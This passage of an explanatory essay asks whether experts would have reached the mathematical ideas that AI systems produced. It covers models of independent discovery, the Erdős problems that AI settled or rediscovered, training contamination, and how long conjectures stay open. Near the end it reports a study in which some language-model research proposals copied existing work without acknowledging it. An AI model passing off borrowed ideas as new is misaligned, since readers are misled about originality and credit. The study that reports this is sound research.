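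These lists show that multiples happen, but Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they can't show how common multiples are. Calculating a rate also requires a count of singletons, and none of these collectors tried to list every discovery in a field. It is also hard to see what evidence could refute Merton's hypothesis. People usually stop looking for a result once somebody has published it, so any singleton might have become a multiple if it hadn't been published. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2018) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

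In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) says that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists, and of what competence, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned funding agencies that if they cut a problem down to a single grant to avoid wasteful duplication, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

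He also thought that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to match that one person's work. On this view, an AI's idea could be beyond almost any single expert, yet a large field would still be fairly likely to reach it without the AI.

### Attempts to measure a rate

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once in their career. Clancy finds it more useful that 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. At that rate, a researcher would have a 63% chance of being anticipated at least once over about forty projects.

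The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape normally submit it to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps the submission confidential until the paper appears. The archive covers almost the whole field, so it records finished work by teams that had not yet seen each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer, counting teams that worked on closely related proteins.

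Painter and colleagues studied 3,488 technical terms that entered evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. They found that 5.6% had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery, because the same author may have written the papers. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one involved independent invention, that is only about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from a comparable period.

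All of these figures cover only the time from the start of a project until somebody else's result becomes public. A rate of 2.9% therefore doesn't mean that 97% of protein structures would have stayed unknown without the team that found them. Clancy roughly estimates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. He thinks a rate near 10% is plausible for important ideas, and the protein data support him. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. He thinks the ideas most likely to be lost are those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect", since few people look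 for them.

One way round the problem of publication is to study scientists who could not read each other's work. After the First World War began, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, according to Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended, which we would not expect if discoveries were simply waiting for somebody to make them. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might have helped, when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. But neither separation was complete, and scientists working on different topics could still have reached the same major results. A much better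 test than any of the lists would be Clancy's suggestion to take the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and check how many had an American counterpart.

### A model of the number of discoverers

If N people work independently and each has the same small chance p of finding an idea, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np). The expected number of discoverers is Np, usually written λ. The chance of exactly k discoverers is then approximately e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, which is the Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues attribute this model to Merton.

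If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an idea, λ is 1, meaning an average of one discoverer per idea. Because they don't coordinate, there is still a chance of e^(−1), or 37%, that nobody finds it, and a 63% chance that at least one person does. The chance of exactly one discoverer is also 37%, so the chance of two or more is 26%. Of the ideas that somebody finds, 42% (26/63) are therefore multiples.

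The model assumes that every idea has the same expected number of discoverers, λ, which cannot be right. A common way to relax this is to let λ vary from idea to idea according to a gamma distribution, a family of distributions for positive quantities. For a given mean, a smaller shape parameter makes the values more unequal. With a mean of 1 and a shape of 0.5, about a quarter of ideas have a λ below 0.1, while about one in twelve has a λ above 3. The chance that nobody finds an idea is the average of e^(−λ), which for a gamma distribution with mean m and shape r is (1 + m/r)^(−r). In this example it is 3^(−0.5), or 58%. The chance that at least one person finds an idea is therefore 42%, compared with 63% when every idea has λ = 1, though the average number of discoverers is 1 in both cases.

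The loss comes from the easy ideas. A second or tenth discoverer of an easy idea raises the average without making it more likely that somebody finds a hard one. Suppose half of all ideas have an expected number of discoverers of 2 and the other half have 0. People then find 86% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. How easy an idea is depends partly on how many people are looking, because λ is the product of attention and each person's chance of finding the idea. The proof about primitive sets was short, but so few people were looking in the right place that its expected number of discoverers was probably low.

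| Number of discoverers | All ideas alike | Unequal ideas (gamma, shape 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| One | 36.8% | 19.2% |
| Two | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| Three | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Four | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Historians can never observe the ideas in the first row, which nobody discovered, and they cannot estimate how many there are from the next two rows alone. In both columns, ideas with one discoverer are twice as common as ideas with two, so historians who counted only those could not tell whether people had missed 37% of ideas or 58%. Ideas with five or more discoverers are about thirteen times as common if ideas are unequal. The share of discoveries that are multiples also rises, from 42% to 54%, so a field can have a higher share of multiples and still miss more ideas.

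### A long tail, and how to measure it

Li and colleagues tested the Poisson model on four collections: Merton's, Simonton's, 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they drew from citation data for 1900 to 2020. All four had a long tail, with more discoveries made by many people than the model predicts. Inequality between ideas would produce such a tail, so the second column above is probably closer to the truth than the first. The shape of 0.5 is an illustration, not a fit to any of these collections.

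Finding multiples in citation data requires a way to tell that two papers did the same thing. Li and colleagues use a measure that most researchers call the disruption index, and which they reinterpret as a measure of displacement. For any paper, they count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (N_k). The score is

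D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 100 cite only the references, D is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for most papers. Because a few references usually collect most of the citations, Li and colleagues argue that a high score means the paper has displaced its most cited reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.88, and its most cited reference is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken proposal of a triple helix. Papers that displaced the same reference count as candidates for a multiple. A language model, Llama-3.1-405B, identified the 624 cases from 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2.

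Whether two papers displace the same reference is a loose test of whether they made the same discovery. In support of the test, Li and colleagues report that 62% of high-scoring papers share a field label with their most cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But the labels are as broad as "molecular biology", and two papers can supersede the same work with quite different discoveries. The measure also doesn't test whether the discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper as an independent proposal of the double helix, though Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's measurements.

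The score also has a more technical flaw that affects simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that a single citation between twin papers can move the score from 1 to −1. Suppose that a hundred later papers cite both twins and nothing older. If neither twin cites the other, each scores 1. If one twin cites the other, all hundred papers now cite both it and one of its references, so they move from N_i to N_j and its score falls to −1. Two teams announced the J/ψ particle on the same day in 1974 and cited each other in print. Their papers would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without those citations, but actually scored −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles get their mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited the independent paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, which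 scores 0.15. A threshold of 0.2 therefore excludes all four papers.

Kim and colleagues propose a different measure, which places each paper in a mathematical space according to the papers that lead to it and follow from it. They searched physics journals for pairs published in the same year that later papers had used in the most similar way, and checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. They judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which left 34 that were independent.

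Li and colleagues conclude that the long tail undermines Merton's mathematics but supports his claim that discoveries are inevitable. The tail doesn't support that claim. It describes how many people found each idea that somebody found, but it doesn't show what share of breakthroughs were made independently by more than one person. If anything, it counts against inevitability, because for a fixed average number of discoverers per idea, a longer tail usually goes with more ideas that nobody finds.

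### When are two discoveries the same, and independent?

Historians who define "the same discovery" loosely will count more independent discoveries than those who define it strictly, even from the same records. Conservation of energy is often cited as a case with many discoverers, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn denied that they had all discovered the same thing. Whitty quotes him as describing instead the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others soon put the theory together. Whitty suggests that mathematics allows a finer comparison, because one can ask whether two people proved the same theorem.

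Even discoveries made separately may not be independent in the sense the model needs. Two mathematicians proved the prime number theorem in 1896, but both followed a plan Bernhard Riemann had set out in 1859. Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a conjecture of van der Waerden around 1980, and both used the same inequality from the 1930s. Around 2003, three separate proofs appeared that a fact about the sizes of subgroups also holds for algebraic structures called Moufang loops, and all three relied on one 70-page classification from 1987. Whitty calls such a source an "unlocking idea". The best example of real independence is probably the Bernoulli numbers, which appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713.

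When an idea's discoverers shared a source, the idea was less certain to be found than their number suggests. Suppose that discoverers always come in threes, because three students hear the same lecture and would all miss the idea without it, while the average is still one discoverer per idea. The expected number of such groups is then a third per idea, and the chance that an idea gets any discoverer is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%, compared with 63% if discoverers were independent.

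Whitty also expects independent discoveries of the same result to become rarer in mathematics as proofs depend on more advanced techniques, because fewer people can use them and those who can tend to coordinate their work. The unit distance counterexample needed class field theory, so the rate of independent discovery across mathematics probably overstates how many people would have found it.

### From people's discoveries to an AI's

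The fact that people often make the same discovery independently does not show that they would also have made the AI's discovery. Historical counts of discoveries made once or more than once include only ideas that people found, so even a perfect count could not show whether some ideas are out of human reach in principle.

The inference also leaves out how AI results on old problems come to public attention. Such a problem is in the news because people failed to solve it, which makes it a poor sample of the ideas that people had a chance to find. In the gamma model, if a first round of effort produces no discoverer, the idea is more likely to be one of the hard ones. The expected number of discoverers in a second, equal round then falls from 1 to 1/3, and the chance of at least one falls from 42% to 23%. If all ideas were equally hard, the chance would still be 63% after a failed first round.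 There is some selection in the other direction, because AI companies and users try many open problems, and the ones AI solves are probably easier than the ones it doesn't. Nobody has published the full list of attempts needed to weigh the two effects.

When two AI models make the same discovery, they are less independent than Seki and Bernoulli were, because companies train their models on largely the same public text. Claude Mythos, for example, reportedly found the OpenAI model's construction for the unit distance problem as well as one of its own. Copies of a single model are even less independent, and a model whose training data include the first proof may just be reproducing it. Agreement between models does suggest that an idea lies fairly close to the published literature, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people would have looked for it.

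A high rate of independent discovery is evidence that experts could have reached an AI's idea when that idea resembles the ones counted. If half of the discoveries in a busy field were made independently more than once, and a model answered a question the field had posed a month earlier, experts would probably have found the answer soon. The same rate would give little reason to think they would soon have solved a problem that the field had failed to solve for sixty years.

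A low rate of independent discovery supports a different claim, that an idea might well have gone unfound for years without the person or AI that found it. By Clancy's estimates, this is true of most ideas, including those that people find. The typical research paper has no rival, and he calculates that it has a better than even chance of having none for two decades. So the absence of a human rival is not a sign that an AI's idea was unusually hard to find.

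## How close had earlier work come?

Rates of independent discovery describe whole fields, so they are only a rough guide to any single idea. The earlier literature is often better evidence. An *antecedent* is earlier human work that contains the idea, part of it, or a closely related idea. Most antecedents don't contain the whole idea, but if one does, people reached the idea without the AI and no estimate is needed.

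### A scale of antecedents

| What earlier work contains | What follows about experts' reach |
|---|---|
| The same result | People reached the idea. The AI found it again or looked it up. |
| The same method, used on a similar problem | Experts had the means and probably only needed to try them here, so they overlooked the idea. |
| All the parts, which nobody had joined | Experts could understand the idea, but joining the parts may have been easy or very hard. |
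| The idea itself, which experts stated and rejected | Experts could think of the idea but did not see its worth. |
| Nothing that a search could find | Very little. The idea may be hard, the question obscure or the search poor. |

Nearly every proof uses parts that are already in print, so finding those parts is weak evidence that earlier work had come close. Almost all the ingredients of the unit distance counterexample were in print, for instance, but it still took eighty years to find.

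A *dismissed antecedent* is an idea that experts knew of and judged bad, pointless or hopeless. For example, Go teachers used to warn students against some of the moves that programs later made popular. A dismissed antecedent proves that people could think of the idea, but somebody also has to see that it is worth the effort. A chess player can list every legal move in a position within a minute, but she still has to recognise the best one. If experts stated an idea and rejected it, their judgement was the obstacle, and other experts with the same training would probably have judged it the same way. A dismissed antecedent can therefore be better evidence that an idea was out of reach in practice than a lack of earlier work, which may only mean that nobody considered the idea.

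It also matters why experts rejected an idea. Experts who drop an idea because the calculation would take too long may return to it when computers get faster, but experts who think it pointless have no such reason to return. Tsimerman falls somewhere between experts who rejected the idea and people who never had it, because he did not explore fields of growing degree but did not judge that doing so would be a mistake.

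### Problems that were "open" because nobody had found the paper

The Erdős problems are the best place to apply this scale, because people and AI systems have searched the literature on hundreds of them. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems. In their own account, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they also report published partial progress on ten others and a corrected misprint in one more.

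Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Weil then announced them as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Some critics then exaggerated in the opposite direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own, but according to Sawhney, it told him that there was a reference.

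Weil's mistake was easy to make because of how the site used the word "open". At the end of that month it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke explain that in practice this meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label therefore doesn't show that anyone had spent time trying to solve the problem.

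### Google's search through 700 problems

Google DeepMind tested how many of the open problems an AI system could settle, and how many of those people had settled already. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they gave all 700 problems that the site then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, between 2 and 9 December 2025. The agent checks its own answers, and 212 passed its check. Mathematicians could not settle on a grade for 12 of these, partly because some of the questions are open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows:

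- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct but answered a misread or badly worded version of the question, often a trivial one.
- 13 were correct and answered the question Erdős meant.

People had already solved nine of the 13 problems. The agent identified the existing solution in five of these cases, and in four it produced a solution that the mathematicians later found in earlier work. The remaining four solutions appeared to be new, though two answered only one part of a multi-part question.

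The number of solutions counted as new fell from nine as the team searched further, as outside experts read the solutions, and again after publication. An earlier version of the paper listed five new solutions and eight old ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, still gives those figures. The number fell each time because someone had found earlier work, not because the mathematics was wrong. Feng and colleagues found it harder to tell whether a solution was already in the literature than to check whether it was correct.

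They conclude that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think the right expert could easily have dealt with any of them, with the possible exception of problem 1051. Hindsight can bias such a judgement, but this one has unusually good support, since people had dealt with nine of the thirteen. The judgement doesn't extend to the other 687 problems, which were probably harder on the whole.

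### From an identical result to a shared method

| Problem | Closest earlier work that people found | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A theorem of Erdős and Newman, 1977 | Same result |
| 1089 | A remark in a paper of 1981 | Same result |
| 397 | A question in a Chinese selection test, 2012 | Same result |
| 659 | A blog post of 2014 with one case missing | Nearly the same result |
| 935 | A website comment of November 2025 | Same result |
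| 728 | Pomerance's work on related questions | Same method |
| 652 | A published theorem that gives the answer almost at once | All the parts |
| 1051 | Results on closely related problems and a classical criterion | Some of the parts |

People overlooked an existing solution to Problem 333, even though it was by Erdős himself. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who worked with Price, announced on Bloom's site that an AI had solved the problem, which he believed was the first of its kind. Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed to the 1977 paper a few hours later. The paper's theorem immediately settles the question, even though Erdős published the question three years later.

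Problem 397 is about the numbers in the middle of every second row of Pascal's triangle, which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. It asks whether there are only finitely many ways to choose two different sets of these numbers with the same product. Aletheia found an infinite family of such pairs. In the first, the 3rd, 4th and 50th numbers have the same product as the 2nd, 6th and 49th. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof tool by the company Harmonic, later gave the same answer. Somebody then noticed that the problem was essentially a question that one person on a forum had thought "too easy", from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

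Problem 1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, four points guarantee two distances, because at most three points can all be equally far apart. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered the question in a remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. In their part of combinatorics, people ask instead how large a set can be if it determines at most s distances. Erdős's number is one more than the answer for s = n − 1, but someone who searched for his wording would not have found the remark.

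Wouter van Doorn found the construction that Aletheia used for problem 935 before Aletheia did. He works for a customer service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics. He posted the construction on another problem's page on 20 November 2025, twelve days before Aletheia's run began. The comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and Feng and colleagues found no visit to that page in the agent's logs. The two discoveries therefore appear to have been independent, and van Doorn's is direct evidence that a person could find this construction.

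By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Barreto had Aristotle verify the logic, and this time nobody found the result in print. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously by AI", after some feedback on a first attempt, but added that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and it seems to be modelled on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. Tao explained the missing literature by noting that Erdős had misstated the problem, and that the site's users had worked out what he probably meant only in the previous few months. Experts had therefore had months instead of decades to solve the intended problem, and few of them knew it existed, so the idea belongs among those that experts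 overlooked.

### Terence Tao's list

Tao started a public page to track such cases. It puts AI solutions where people did little of the work in separate tables, depending on whether anyone has found comparable literature. The page's users stopped updating it after 30 June 2026, and *From Solvers to Research* gives these final counts.

| Category on Tao's page | Comparable earlier literature | Problems |
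|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | None found | 57 |
| AI alongside literature | Found afterwards | 24 |
| AI building on literature | Known beforehand | 37 |

Another 116 problems appear under collaborations where people did a significant part, and 77 under literature searches with AI.

If no problem appears in more than one row, people know of comparable earlier work for 61 of the 118, or just over half. The first two rows give a more useful figure. They cover the 81 cases where nobody knew of earlier work when the AI produced its solution, and people later found some for 24 of them, or 30%. The true share is probably higher, because further searching can only move problems from the first row to the second, and people had had little time to search for the newest results.

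The figures have other weaknesses. Users added cases selectively, nobody recorded how many problems the AI systems had failed to solve, and some of the listed solutions are partial, unverified or wrong. Literature labelled "comparable" can also contain a similar result rather than the same one.

In early 2026 Tao noticed a trade-off between how much an AI did by itself and how new the solution was. Solutions that AI systems found alone were short and mostly used a standard technique, and for many of them people then found a very similar result by a similar method. Moderately difficult and novel solutions came from people and AI working together. The later unit distance counterexample doesn't fit this pattern well.

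### Contamination

A solution may be in print without any expert in the field knowing of it, and an AI may still have been trained on it. *Contamination* is the degree to which a solution already existed in the AI's training literature. That literature may have contained a complete proof, a sketch, or only a technique.

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. It picks up ways of arguing, along with facts and phrases, but usually keeps no record of which document each one came from. On a new problem, it can combine steps it learned from different papers and cite none of them. Neither the model nor its user can easily tell a remembered argument from a new one. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and think problem 1089 is a very likely case. The Bannais' 1981 paper doesn't appear in the agent's logs, but its 1983 sequel appears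 many times.

Researchers can read a system's logs to see what it looked up, but not what it absorbed in training. They can also compare a model's training cutoff with the date a solution appeared. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, 17 of which people or AI systems had solved by 29 October. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned these 17 solutions from text that appeared after August. Comparing dates doesn't help, however, if a solution had been in print for decades without being noticed. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the accompanying paper by Bloom and others, accepts that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

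Even people who write problems to avoid contamination can miss it. For a test called First Proof, eleven mathematicians set questions from their own unpublished work, first trying them on language models to make sure no answer was available. Scientific American reported that a partial proof of the question set by Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, soon turned up in an archived copy of his website.

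Contamination matters more for how much credit an AI deserves than for what people could have reached. A model deserves little credit for problem 1089 if it copied the 1981 remark and more if it worked out the answer independently, but in both cases two people had the answer in 1981. Van Doorn's comment is equally good evidence of what people could have reached, although Aletheia almost certainly never saw it.

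### Borrowed ideas in AI research proposals

The Erdős problems are a special case because each has a precise statement that one can look for. In most fields it is harder to say whether two ideas are the same. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities between existing work and 50 research documents that language models had written. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel and feasible such ideas were.

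The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. None of these documents acknowledged its source, and built-in plagiarism detectors missed the copying. In controlled experiments, automated detectors also did badly at catching ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarised.

With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The count also depends on the instructions, because an expert asked to look for similarities will find more of them than one asked to rate originality, and some similarities may be looser than others. But experts can only recognise work that they know or manage to find, so some of the other 38 documents may have had sources too. In those 12 cases, at least, people had already had the ideas, and a reader who trusted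 a general impression of novelty would have credited them to the AI.

### Searches that find too little, and searches that find too much

A literature search can miss earlier work that is in another language, in a student contest, on a blog or, like the Bannais' remark, in different technical terms. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that an idea can also be missing from every document while all its parts are in print. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

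Swanson's best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, a condition where cold makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten. Medical articles on the syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and platelets that clumped more easily. Other articles reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of articles hardly ever cited each other. Swanson, a physicist by training, read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it did help patients whose syndrome was not caused by another disease.

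A search for "fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome" in 1985 would have found no earlier work connecting the two, but the idea was well within human reach. One person found it by reading the articles on both topics and looking for a connection. Language models are trained on an enormous number of separate literatures, so many of their contributions may be connections that a person could have found in the same way.

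A search can also make earlier work seem closer than it was. Merton used the term *adumbrationism* for the habit of people who dislike a claim to novelty, look for earlier versions of the idea, and treat the faintest resemblance as the same idea. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it. A sentence that meant little in its own time can look like an anticipation to a reader who knows the later idea.

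Some judgements about the Erdős problems are open to this objection. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that all the AI solutions with no known earlier source had been discovered years ago, perhaps as unnoticed special cases of general theorems, and not thought worth publishing. That may be true, given how often the team found earlier sources. But no search could refute it, so it can't count as evidence about any particular solution. They also describe GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 205 as similar in spirit to a heuristic argument by van Doorn. A heuristic argument gives reasons to expect a result without proving it, and the proof may have been the hard part.

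### A criterion for closeness

One way to avoid both errors is to count earlier work as close if a competent expert who had that work and the problem, but not the AI's answer, would have drawn the idea from it within a stated time. Vague forerunners fail this test because they would not lead an expert to any particular idea. Work in an unfamiliar vocabulary can pass it. An expert who had both the Bannais' remark and problem 1089 would see the answer in minutes.

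Giving an expert the right paper is itself a hint. In Gowers's terms, choosing one paper from a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, and choosing one from a million takes about 20. So it makes sense to ask the question both about an expert who has only the relevant paper and about one who must find it in an ordinary library. The first answer measures how much of the idea was already there, and the second is closer to what would have happened without the AI. The two answers differ sharply for problem 333. The 1977 theorem settles the problem at once, but Barreto and Price missed the paper even though they had a whole library to search.

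The criterion needs to change when an idea appeared in earlier work but was rejected there, because an expert who reads that work already has the idea. The question then is whether she would find a reason to pursue it despite the rejection.

Specialists had the ingredients for a proof of the 1966 conjecture on primitive sets for decades without combining them, which comes close to a test of whether they could have reached the idea without the AI. Listing Erdős's 1935 paper and the von Mangoldt identity in hindsight as close antecedents of the proof overstates how close earlier work came.

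## How long would experts have taken?

Earlier work can show that experts had come close to an idea, but not how long they would have taken to reach it. Any claim that an AI saved a field ten or fifty years depends on this *time to discovery*, but people usually give the age of the problem instead. The conjecture about primitive sets was sixty years old when GPT-5.4 Pro proved it, and the unit distance conjecture was eighty.

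A problem's age is a poor measure of how long experts would have taken to solve it, because the time depends on how much expert effort the problem has already received. Suppose three mathematicians have each spent a month on a problem from 1976, and twenty have each spent a year on a problem from 2016. The older problem has had three months of work and the newer one twenty years, which is eighty times as much. Bloom, who chose the problems for Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, writes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the Erdős problems that AI solved until his website made them popular. For such a problem, most of the decades since Erdős posed it should hardly count. Bloom makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

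Even well-known conjectures take very different lengths of time to prove. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

### How long conjectures stay open

In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland forecast in New Scientist that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland based their forecast on how long 18 solved problems had taken. Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out those that have gone unsolved longest, which makes the typical wait look too short.

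Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included the open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found dates for 144, 60 settled and 84 still open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly the same rate as the world's population. This growth distorts the waiting times, because most conjectures are recent, and one from 1980 cannot yet have taken a century. To correct for this, they simulated conjectures that appeared at a growing rate, gave each a random time to proof, and looked for the distribution that best reproduced the real list. They fitted only waits of at least twenty years, because they suspected that the list was missing many conjectures settled sooner.

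The simplest distribution that fitted was an exponential with a rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and the sample was too small to choose between them. Under the exponential, an open conjecture has about an 18% chance of being resolved in the next twenty years, however long it has already been open.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reached a lower rate from similar data. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020 (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts each open conjecture as unsolved up to its present age, without assuming anything about what happens later. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, which gives a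 rate of about 0.006 a year, or an 11% chance of being solved in twenty years. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies a half-life of 69 years.

Both samples come from Wikipedia, so they are not independent, and both contain only conjectures that people remember. As Bergal points out, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and a hard conjecture may become famous because it is hard. The first bias makes waits look shorter and the second makes them look longer. Neither sample is much help in estimating the wait for an obscure question that a few specialists once considered.

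Hisano and Sornette also forecast a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, and they say this takes account of the growing number of mathematicians. But 41% is also almost exactly the chance that a problem posed in 1971, as this one was, would be solved within 53 years at a constant rate of 0.01 per year. That calculation ignores the 41 years the problem had already gone unsolved by 2012. Counting from 2012, the same rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution by 2024. Mathematicians had not solved the problem by the end of 2024, which is little evidence against either figure.

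### What a long wait shows

If the rate is constant, a problem's age doesn't help predict when somebody will solve it. That would be surprising if some problems are easier than others, because people should solve the easy ones first. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how large this effect can be.

Suppose each problem has its own constant rate of discovery λ, the expected number of discoveries in a twenty-year period. The chance that the problem is still open after k periods is e^(−kλ). As in the model for the number of discoverers, let λ vary between problems according to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 0.5, which has density proportional to λ^(−0.5) e^(−0.5λ).

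To find the share of problems still open after k periods, we multiply this density by e^(−kλ) and add up over all values of λ. The exponents combine into e^(−(0.5 + k)λ), and the integral is proportional to (0.5 + k)^(−0.5). Dividing by its value at k = 0 gives the share still open:

S(k) = (1 + 2k)^(−0.5).

For a gamma distribution with mean m and shape r, the same steps give (1 + km/r)^(−r). The chance that a problem falls in the next period, if it has been open for k periods, is

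1 − S(k + 1)/S(k) = 1 − √((2k + 1)/(2k + 3)).

A new problem therefore has a chance of 1 − √(1/3), or 42%, of being solved in its first twenty years. If it is still unsolved after eighty years, k is 4, and the chance of it being solved in the next twenty is 1 − √(9/11), or about 9.5%.

| Years open | Average λ of problems still open | Chance of a solution in the next 20 years | Further years until half are solved |
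|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 42% | 30 |
| 20 | 1/3 | 23% | 90 |
| 40 | 1/5 | 15% | 150 |
| 60 | 1/7 | 12% | 210 |
| 80 | 1/9 | 9.5% | 270 |

In this example, the chance falls because each failure to solve a problem is evidence that its λ was low from the start. The problems don't become harder with time.

A low λ can mean either that a problem gets little attention or that attention to it rarely succeeds. A problem with λ = 1/9 may be nine times as hard as the average problem, or it may be no harder and get a ninth of the attention. Waiting times can't distinguish between these cases. If the problem was merely neglected, twenty years of normal attention from experts would give them a 63% chance of solving it, the figure for λ = 1. If it was hard and already had normal attention, the chance would stay at about 10%. For the unit distance conjecture, neglect is part of the explanation even though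 many people worked on it, because few of them met Bloom's condition of seriously trying to disprove it.

The rates fitted to real conjectures are constant, which is consistent with this example because attention has grown. If the attention each problem gets rises by 2% a year, in line with Hisano and Sornette's figure for population growth, the yearly chance of a solution in the example starts at 5%, falls to about 1.2% after eighty years, and then levels off just above 1%. Waits of more than twenty years would then look roughly exponential, even though the problems differ enormously. The example's numbers are invented, so the match with the fitted rate of 0.01 is a coincidence, but the example shows that a constant rate is not evidence that problems are alike.

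### Inventions that came late

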